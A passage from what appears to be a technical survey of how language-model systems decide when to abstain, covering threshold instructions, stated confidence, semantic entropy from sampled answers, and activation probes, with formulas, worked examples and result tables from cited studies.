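The added line had a much larger effect than the threshold. Without it, a stricter threshold slightly reduced abstention when it should have increased it. On up to 40% of a model's questions, its decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. For instance, it might decline at one threshold but answer at a stricter one. With the added line, abstention was already high and had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with this line, and their rates also rose by at most 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

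Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models largely ignored the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

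The models' decisions were also only weakly related to the confidence they stated. They answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This differs from Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model commits to an answer. Kumaran used much larger models and showed them their answer before they decided, while Moon's models decided as they replied and stated nearly the same high confidence for most answers.

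Training only partly improved compliance. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but the model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. Both versions were sensitive to wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions they answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% and 5% to at least 93%.

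Applying the threshold outside the model avoids these inconsistencies, because raising the threshold can never increase coverage. Moon tested such a rule on P(True), recalibrated with labels from the same set of questions. At t = 0.5, models using this rule answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while models given the added line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. The average scores were 0.592 with the rule and 0.525 with the added line, compared with 0.5 for declining every question. At t = 0.75, there was no clear difference between the two methods. External thresholds can also help with stated confidence. Moon cites *RiskEval* (2026), in which models hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty changed, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores.

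## Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

A system can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Like stated confidence, this signal needs only the model's text, but the model doesn't have to describe its own certainty. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the formula and tested it on newer models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

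### From ten samples to a score

The system samples M answers at a fixed temperature, groups those with the same meaning and counts the answers in each group. If group c contains n of the M answers, the two usual scores are

$$\text{agreement} = \max_c \frac{n_c}{M}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M}\log\frac{n_c}{M}.$$

The system declines if agreement is below a threshold, or if entropy is above a threshold. Suppose seven of ten samples give Canberra as the capital of Australia, two give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. Agreement is 0.7, and entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2, which gives 1.16 bits for the same samples, so an entropy threshold only makes sense with its unit.

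| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

Agreement depends only on the size of the largest group of answers, while entropy also rises as the other answers split into more groups. Entropy therefore produces fewer ties, since with ten samples it can take about 40 values and agreement can take only ten.

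Both scores describe the question more than any particular answer to it. If seven of ten samples name Canberra and two name Sydney, but the system returns a greedy answer of "Sydney", an agreement of 0.7 is misleading because only two samples support the answer the user sees. The system can instead return the most common answer, or score the greedy answer by the share of samples that match it, as Gabriel and Wang did.

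If token probabilities are available, the system can weight each group by the probabilities of the answers in it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{c'}\sum_{s \in c'} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose the probabilities add up to 0.60 for Canberra, 0.15 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. Dividing by the total of 0.80 gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, which have an entropy of 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalized probabilities, which can add up to more than 1 before the division.

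The formula in Kuhn and colleagues instead averages −log P(c | x) over the groups, giving each group equal weight, however small it is. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 1.42, while the later formula gives 0.80. The two papers use the same name for their formulas, so a developer who borrows a threshold has to check which formula it belongs to.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

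Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that either can be inferred from the other. The system attaches the question to each answer before comparing them, because "Paris" on its own isn't a complete claim. The first answer starts a group, and the system compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

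Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, to compare answers. They checked 300 of its decisions by hand on each of two question sets, and 93% and about 95% were correct. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, accuracy fell to 61% because many of the answers were nonsensical. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their comparisons because its decisions agreed well with human raters'.

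The two-way test can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the launch date of a television service, some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers formed two groups and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. For one experiment on longer texts, they used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would group these two answers together, but it can also hide real disagreement. If "1998" starts a group, then "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" could both join it.

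### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. They drew ten samples per question and labeled answers with ROUGE-L. These are AUROCs for the largest model:

| Signal | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
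| Length-normalized entropy, without grouping | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, the samples fell into an average of 3.9 groups by meaning when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy did much better than P(True), although the P(True) prompt contained only ten worked examples. But grouping by meaning added just 0.01 to 0.03 over ordinary entropy, so most of the signal came from the variation among samples.

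Grouping had a larger effect in the later study. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, which leave more room for different wordings. They tested six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, Google queries and simple arithmetic problems. The models got no supporting passages. The entropy came from ten samples at temperature 1, and GPT-4 judged a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. These are average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

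| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between the two might be smaller for stronger models. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers performed about as well as the one that weights them by probability, so developers without access to token probabilities lose little.

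The study also applied the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers checked 150 claims from them by hand and found 45 false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the system averaged the entropies. The system did not regenerate whole sentences because a new version might mention the person's family where the old one mentioned a profession. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True), but P(True) gave slightly better accuracy when the system declined at least a fifth of the claims.

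GPT-4 often refused to answer these questions. Ten replies of "unknown" would have an entropy of zero because they agree perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the replies contained words such as "unknown" or "not available". Any system that samples from a model trained to abstain needs a similar rule.

### When every sample repeats the same mistake

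Suppose all ten samples give Sydney as the capital of Australia. They form one group, so agreement is 1 and entropy is 0. These are the best possible scores, so the system returns the wrong answer. A threshold can prevent this only by making the system decline every question. If 8% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, its risk can't fall below 8% with this signal. Such errors may explain the floor on risk that Phillips and colleagues found for entropy-based signals on biomedical questions.

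Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, errors in which the answer changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets might answer correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. They acknowledge that this excludes errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text and systematic failures of reasoning. Their average AUROC of 0.790 still covers both kinds of error, because they labeled answers only as right or wrong.

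Post-training can turn an arbitrary error into a consistent one by concentrating probability on a single answer. Suppose a base model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. Ten samples will all give that answer less than 1% of the time. If post-training raises the probability to 0.95, they will all give it about 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors rose over the successive versions of Tülu 3, which suggests that this does happen.

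Samples agree more often at a low sampling temperature. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2, ten samples all name Sydney 11% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 55% of the time at 0.5. Higher temperatures reveal more disagreement but also produce more bad samples. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5 on both question sets, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and report that sampling details made little difference.

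Drawing more samples does little to fix this. If the model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, 100 samples will all agree in more than a third of cases, and a single different answer would raise the entropy only to 0.06. A signal that doesn't rely on disagreement, such as a probe, may catch some of these errors.

### When several answers are right

Answers can also vary when all of them are correct. Asked to name a planet larger than Earth, a model might answer Jupiter three times, Saturn three times, Uranus twice and Neptune twice. The entropy is 1.37, well above the 0.80 of the Canberra example. A system that declines when entropy exceeds 1 would decline this question, even though all ten answers are correct.

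Ambiguous questions have the same effect. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gives models a working definition of an ambiguous question as one that has several interpretations, has a correct answer that depends on the interpretation, lacks context, or could refer to different people, times or places. Many ordinary questions meet this definition. For example, the answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?", a question from *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), depends on the date.

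A language model's samples can vary because the model lacks knowledge or because the question allows several answers, and a high entropy doesn't show which. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty inherent in the data aleatoric. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, while Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two.

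A model that lacks the answer should decline, but a model faced with an ambiguous question can ask what the user means. *CLAM* (2022) tests the second approach on 200 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous questions derived from TriviaQA. Asking for clarification greatly improved accuracy on the ambiguous questions and did not affect accuracy on the others. For the planet question, the system should just return one of the answers rather than decline or ask for clarification.

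A system would first have to recognize whether a question is ambiguous. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* tested whether a language model could do this on AmbigQA, a set of Google queries with human labels for ambiguity. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. The paper suggests that nearly all questions may be somewhat ambiguous, in which case the labels are partly arbitrary.

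Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness of semantic entropy. If the only reference answer to the planet question is "Jupiter", the evaluation counts "Saturn" as an error, and the high entropy appears to have detected it. The evaluation must accept every correct answer to show that the system declined a good one.

### Extracted answers in reasoning tasks

Mathematics and multiple-choice questions don't need an entailment model. A program extracts the final number or letter from each response, treats 26 and 26.00 as equal, and counts how often each answer occurs. Responses with the same final answer are counted together even if their reasoning differs completely.

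Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested this on two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). They used 50 problems from GSM8K, 50 questions from MMLU and 30 prompts of their own with a formal constraint, such as listing three colors in a particular data format. For each of the 520 combinations of model and prompt, they drew five samples at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer.

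All five samples agreed in 421 cases, and 40 of those answers were wrong. The samples disagreed in the other 99 cases, where 61 answers were wrong. These counts and the paper's results for other thresholds give the following choices:

| Rule for answering | Highest entropy allowed | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five samples agree | 0 | 81.0% | 9.5% |
| At least four agree | 0.50 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
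| Always answer | none | 100% | 19.4% |

Declining whenever any samples disagreed halved the risk, but it also withheld 38 correct answers. Of the 101 errors, 40 remained because the samples all agreed, so a stricter threshold could not remove them. A developer with a 5% target risk could not have used this signal.

Arana and colleagues found the same coverage and accuracy for every threshold from 0 to 0.5, and concluded that the threshold needs no careful tuning. Tuning is easy only because five samples can produce so few entropy values. The smallest possible disagreement, four against one, already has an entropy of 0.50, so every threshold below that applies the same rule, which is to answer only when all five samples agree.

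The AUROC was 0.963 on the constraint prompts, 0.680 on GSM8K and 0.656 on MMLU. The first figure is a poor guide because the program recorded only whether each response met the constraint, which is the same as whether it was correct. A system that can run that check can reject bad responses directly and doesn't need a confidence signal. The study also reports that its method did as well as semantic entropy, but its version of semantic entropy also used exact matching, so the comparison can't show how much an entailment model would add on open questions.

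### The cost of sampling

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and more if the system also generates a separate answer to return. If the model reasons before answering, each sample can include a long chain of reasoning. The samples must then be grouped by meaning, which involves comparing pairs of answers in both directions. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the usual procedure compares each answer with only one member of each existing group, so it checks nine pairs if all the answers have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues consider this computation minor next to that of generating the samples when the entailment model is as small as DeBERTa. A large model such as GPT-3.5 would require more.

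Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA and found no significant gain beyond ten. Ten samples still give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If a model gives its main answer 70% of the time, that answer's share among ten samples has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so an observed share of 60% or 80% would not be unusual.

It is less clear whether sampling is the best use of the extra computation. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) compared sampling with letting the model reason for longer before stating its confidence. They tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical. For each question, they calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers that the model gave without reasoning.

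| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence after about 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy from ten answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

With nearly equal compute, sampling ranked answers better, but reasoning made more of them correct. The difference in AUROC on factual questions was small (0.84 against 0.89), while reasoning raised accuracy on mathematics from 25% to 56%. The AUROCs come from different sets of answers, so they don't establish which method would give the lower risk at a given coverage. The study covers only one model and few questions, but it shows that comparing sampling with the form of stated confidence that uses the least compute can overstate sampling's advantage.

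Better statistics can also reduce the number of samples. The counting formula gives an entropy of 0 whether two samples out of two agree or ten out of ten, although ten are much stronger evidence. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, therefore estimate entropy with a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior belief about how the model's answers are distributed over K possible meanings and updates it with each sample. If α is the weight of the prior on each meaning and N the number of samples, the expected entropy in the basic version is

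$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(A + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha + n_j}{A}\,\psi(\alpha + n_j + 1), \qquad A = K\alpha + N,$$

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm for large numbers. With three possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.78 after two matching samples and 0.47 after ten.

The full method also uses token probabilities, so even one sample can be informative. If a sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05, so with three possible meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.23. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate its distribution from 200 other questions in the same set. This step needs no correctness labels, but it ties the estimate to a particular kind of question.

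They tested three models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on four question sets. Their results give these average AUROCs over the 12 combinations:

| Estimator | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Weighted by length-normalized probability | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Counts only | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The advantage is large with two samples and small with five. Ciosek and colleagues also let the number of samples vary, drawing more for a question until the estimate is precise enough. They report that their method reaches the same AUROC as the earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average, or about six instead of ten. The method is no better at detecting unanimous errors, since it estimates the same entropy.

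Developers can also do the repeated sampling before deployment. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that draws two answers to each of several hundred unlabeled questions and records only whether they match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, so the method pools matches over questions whose answers have similar token probabilities. For example, if 100 answers have token probabilities near 0.9 and a second sample agrees with 74 of them, the method converts a token probability of 0.9 to a confidence of 0.74. In deployment, the model generates one answer per question, and the system applies the same conversion to that answer's token probability.

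The rescaling needs no labels but, like other rescalings, it can't improve a poor ranking. A second version tries to do so by training a probe to predict agreement. Zollo and colleagues tested both on nine open reasoning models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and report much better calibration with respect to correctness. They also give a bound that separates the two sources of error:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

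Here C is the reported confidence, Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the probability that another sample would agree with the answer. Adding unlabeled questions reduces the first term on the right. The second term is the average gap between correctness and agreement, and unlabeled questions can't reduce it or be used to measure it. For example, when a model always gives the wrong answer "Sydney", S is 1 and Z is 0.

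## Probes of internal activations

A probe might give a low score even to a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, because the probe learns from answers labeled right or wrong, and the model's activations may differ between the two.

### Building a probe

The developer collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them and labels each answer. While the model answers, the system records the activation vector v at a chosen layer and token. The developer standardizes each number in v by subtracting its mean over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then turns the standardized vector ṽ into a score:

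$$s = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde v + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a vector had only three numbers, with standardized values of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the probe had learned weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −1.0 and a constant of 0.5. The weighted sum would be 0.96 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.96, which gives a score of 0.72. A system with a threshold of 0.75 would withhold the answer.

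A real vector has a few thousand numbers, and the probe has a weight for each. With only a few hundred labelled answers, some set of weights will usually separate right from wrong perfectly in the training data just by chance. The fit therefore penalizes large weights. It minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 - C\sum_i \bigl[h_i \log s_i + (1-h_i)\log(1-s_i)\bigr],$$

where h is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A smaller C keeps the weights closer to zero.

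Zhang and colleagues used the final layer's activations at the last token of the response, ignoring special tokens such as the end marker. They had 10,000 training questions each for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and 5,000 for PopQA, and fitted a separate probe for each combination of model and question set. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test data, then fitted the probe on 80% of the rest. They tried five values of C from 0.001 to 10 and kept the one with the lowest log loss (the bracketed term above, averaged with its sign reversed) on the other 20%. They kept repeated questions on the same side of this split, because a probe could otherwise do well on the 20% by recognizing questions it had been fitted on.

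A probe works only with the version of the model it was fitted to, because further training changes the activations. Zhang and colleagues fitted new probes after training their models for accuracy. The new probes ranked answers about as well as the old ones, but semantic entropy and P(True) often became much worse at ranking Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

### Three targets for a probe

Researchers can train a probe to predict whether a particular answer is correct, how often the model would answer the question correctly, or how much its samples would disagree. These targets need different labels and can give opposite confidence signals, though papers on confidence often treat them as the same thing.

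Selective answering requires an estimate of whether the returned answer is correct. The recipe above trains the probe to predict correctness from activations recorded after the model has answered.

Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction was 2/3. The score comes from the last token of the question, so a system can decline without generating an answer. On unseen TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) separated questions the model got right more than half the time from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) is not quite a probe in the usual sense, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the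 added classifier.

Semantic entropy probes use the activations from a single answer to predict how much sampled answers would disagree. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations while the model gave its greedy answer, then drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, the split falls between 0.3 and 1.4. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each question's group from the activations. Training requires ten samples per question but no correct answers, and the deployed system generates only one answer.

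The targets can diverge widely on a single question. Kadavath and colleagues mention asking a model to name a composite integer (one with a divisor other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four. Suppose it returns 97, which is prime, and ten further samples give ten different numbers.

| Target | Value | What it suggests |
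|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the returned answer | 0 | Decline |
| P(IK) | about 0.75 | Answer, unless the threshold is higher |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 2.30, the maximum | Decline |

If the model returned 51 instead, which is 3 × 17, the correctness label would change to 1, while P(IK) and the entropy would stay the same. For a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, correctness and P(IK) are both 0, but the entropy is also 0, which suggests that the model should answer. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would therefore miss this error, just as sampling does.

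The gap between the correctness of one answer and the model's expected accuracy can be written out. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show that the two Brier scores differ by the variance of correctness. If a model answers a question correctly with probability μ, and a probe gives it the score s before an answer is sampled, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-h)^2\bigr] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

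If the model's expected accuracy on a question is μ = 0.7, a score of 0.7 estimates it perfectly but still has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against the correctness of single sampled answers. No score that depends only on the question can do better. Greedy decoding removes this limit because the question then determines the answer.

The label from a single sampled answer is also a poor guide to expected accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that questions on which one sampled answer was wrong had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. On 500 mathematics problems, they compared a probe trained to predict expected accuracy with an estimate of 0 or 1 obtained by marking one sampled answer. The probe had a lower mean squared error for Qwen3-8B (0.047 against 0.054) and gpt-oss-20b (0.022 against 0.024), but a slightly higher one for Olmo-3-7B (0.037 against 0.035).

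### Where correctness shows up in an answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested which tokens carry the most information about correctness. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Mistral and Llama 3 families answered freely, so the answer was often part of a longer sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only the tokens of "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call these the exact answer tokens and used an instruction-tuned model to find them. For each token position, they fitted linear probes at every layer and chose the best layer on validation data.

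These are some of the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B:

| Token probed | TriviaQA, Mistral | TriviaQA, Llama | Math, Mistral | Math, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Next-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

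The signal was already strong just after the question, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end. Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly all their models and question sets. Probing the last token of the response, the usual choice, can therefore be much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the response is long. For Mistral on TriviaQA, it did worse than probing just after the question.

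Probing activations at the exact answer instead of at the end of the question raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on TriviaQA and by 0.20 to 0.23 on mathematics. On TriviaQA, then, most of what the probe could detect was available before the model wrote anything. One plausible reason for the difference is that whether a model knows a fact is largely settled when it reads the question, while a calculation can still go wrong as the model works through it.

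Reading the exact answer tokens also improved other signals in most cases, though less consistently. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a score based on the lowest token logit (the unnormalized value from which the model computes a token's probability) rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Orgad and colleagues report cases where the activations distinguished the correct answer even though the model kept giving a wrong one.

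### Layers, inputs and classifiers

Orgad and colleagues usually found that the best layers to probe were in the middle or later part of the model. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy was easiest to predict from later layers when answers were short, but often from intermediate layers when answers were full sentences. They suggest that the last layers mainly predict the next token, which in a sentence may have little to do with the model's confidence in its answer. A developer has to choose the layer on validation data, because picking the best of 32 layers on the test data would make the probe look better than it is.

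Token position seems to matter less when the model writes only the answer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 sets of inputs for probes on five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The seven question sets included TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA as well as yes-no and multiple-choice questions, with about 1,000 questions from each. Four-fifths of the answers served for training. These are average results for linear probes on the remaining answers:

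| Input to the probe | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all answer tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Attention to the question relative to earlier answer tokens | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Activations of the last token at the last layer | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Activations averaged over tokens, with every layer kept separate | 0.809 | 0.268 |

The attention input measures how much the model attends to the question, relative to the text it has already written, as it computes each new token. It did about as well as the activations with far fewer numbers. Keeping every layer separate gives the probe the most information but also many more weights to fit, and it did slightly worse than using a single layer. All four AUROCs are close, so when answers are short, the simplest input, the last token at the last layer, works nearly as well as the best one.

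The calibration errors are large, given that the classifiers were tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on. One reason may be that Srey and colleagues stopped training when AUROC on validation data stopped improving, and miscalibration doesn't affect AUROC. Zhang and colleagues used log loss, which should favour better-calibrated probes. With either approach, developers shouldn't assume that a probe score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the answer is right.

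Srey and colleagues tried two deeper classifiers on Qwen3-8B, a small neural network with a hidden layer and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring inputs. Both helped when the input was weak, such as a single number summarizing the variation across layers, but barely improved probes on activations or attention. This suggests that a weighted sum can already extract most of the available information about correctness.

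### How many labels, and where they come from

On Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues got useful average AUROCs with about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels brought only modest gains. A developer could label that many answers by hand in a day or two, although setting and checking the threshold would take longer. The training sets all had fewer than 1,000 answers, so these results don't show how much 10,000 would help.

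The quality of the labels matters too. Srey and colleagues trained probes for the same model on three kinds of labels: word overlap (ROUGE), a model trained to check whether two texts agree (AlignScore), and the verdicts of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. The comparison favours them, because the same judge also supplied the test labels. But a check of 100 answers per question set against human labels supports the same choice:

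| Label source | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, agreement with humans | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| Model judge, agreement with humans | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, word overlap mislabelled nearly half the answers. A probe trained on such labels partly learns which answers are worded like the reference.

The prompt also changes the activations. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B for a direct answer, one sentence of reasoning followed by the answer, or step-by-step reasoning. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, and longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. Answer accuracy did not fall, so the probes did not do worse simply because the models made more errors. But for Gemma on mathematics, reasoning improved both answer accuracy and the probe's performance. They recommend direct answers as the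 default, but they tested the models with built-in thinking switched off, so the advice may not hold for reasoning models.

### What a probe has learned

A probe may predict correctness well without detecting whether the model knows the answer to a particular question. Language models get some kinds of question right much more often than others, and their activations encode what a question is about. A probe could therefore learn only that the model usually gets questions about famous actors right and questions about minor politicians wrong. It would then have a good AUROC on a mixture of the two, but could be no better than chance within each group.

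Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted semantic entropy surprisingly well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even from early layers of Llama-2-7B. BioASQ was the only one of their four datasets with many yes-no questions, and sampled answers to such questions tend to have low semantic entropy. The probes could therefore get a high AUROC just by recognizing yes-no questions.

One control is to train a second classifier on the question's words alone, using the same labels. This is usually a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words and word pairs, weighted towards those that appear in few questions. The classifier has no access to the model, so it can only learn which wordings go with correct answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier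 and the rule of always guessing the more common label. If guessing is right 60% of the time, the words-only classifier 71% and the probe 75%, the probe beats guessing by 15 percentage points, but the activations add only 4 points to what the words alone achieve.

Even those 4 points might come from a better representation of the question. TF-IDF ignores most word order and has to learn the importance of every word from the labelled examples, while the activations already contain much of what the model learned about language. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows both weaknesses on other tasks. In detecting toxic text, a TF-IDF classifier's AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. In judging whether text is positive or negative, it reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a method using activations, because phrases like "not bad" depend on how words combine. A words-only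 control trained on 200 answers would therefore be easy for a probe to beat.

A stricter control compares responses to the same question. If a model answers a question correctly in one sample and wrongly in another, topic and difficulty can't explain why a probe scores the two differently. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of control on a looped model, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each response, before the model had stated an answer. Across questions, the activations raised AUROC by only about 0.05 over a baseline that included simple features of the question. Within questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.74 on 73 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response, while the baseline ordered 52% of the pairs correctly. But a DeBERTa text classifier reached 0.72, so much of what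 the probe detected may also have been visible in the text the model had written. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the probe runs from 0.64 to 0.83.

The same study found that a single classifier given 24,576 activation values and a handful of question features gave the features almost no weight and performed like a probe without them. Comparing that classifier with one using only the question features would therefore not isolate what the activations contribute. Compressing the activations before adding the features solved this problem.

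Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, typically around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. The prediction would not have fallen if the probe had learned only the topic of the question, but it might have fallen simply because a passage was present. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length could have tested this.

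Some of the information probes use may not be specific to the model that wrote the answer. Srey and colleagues passed factual claims from one model through another and probed the second model's activations. These probes sometimes matched probes on the first model and occasionally outperformed them. The second model may lack the same facts as the first, or it may detect the false claims itself. Either would help in deciding when to abstain, but neither requires the first model to represent its own uncertainty.

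A probe that relies on topic can still reduce risk as long as users keep asking the same kinds of questions. But if the words-only classifier does equally well, it is the better choice, because it doesn't need the model's weights and can decline before the model generates anything. Its limits are also easier to see. It gives every answer to a question the same score, and it can't reliably score answers on topics missing from its training data.

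## How the signals rank on questions like those they were tuned on

Studies that directly compare several signals differ on which works best. The four comparisons below are in-distribution, meaning each probe was tested on the same kind of questions it was trained on. They mostly use open models with 0.5 to 47 billion parameters, and the two from 2026 use no model larger than 8 billion. The only closed model is GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, so these comparisons can't show how the signals rank on current frontier models.

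### Type of question and length of answer

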